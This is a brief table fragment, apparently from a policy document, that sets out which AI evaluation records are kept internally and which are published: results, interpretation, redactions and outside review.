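| Results | Every attempt at every task | Average, highest score, interval and number of runs; if these are unsafe to publish, whether the model crossed the planned threshold |
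| Interpretation | All significant disagreements and changes to the plan | The conclusion, what would have changed it, and a summary of disagreements |
| Redactions | The original text, kept for at least five years | What kind of information is missing, why, and who has seen it |
| Outside review | The contract and the reviewer's full comments | Who paid, what the reviewer could see and whether the developer could block publication |
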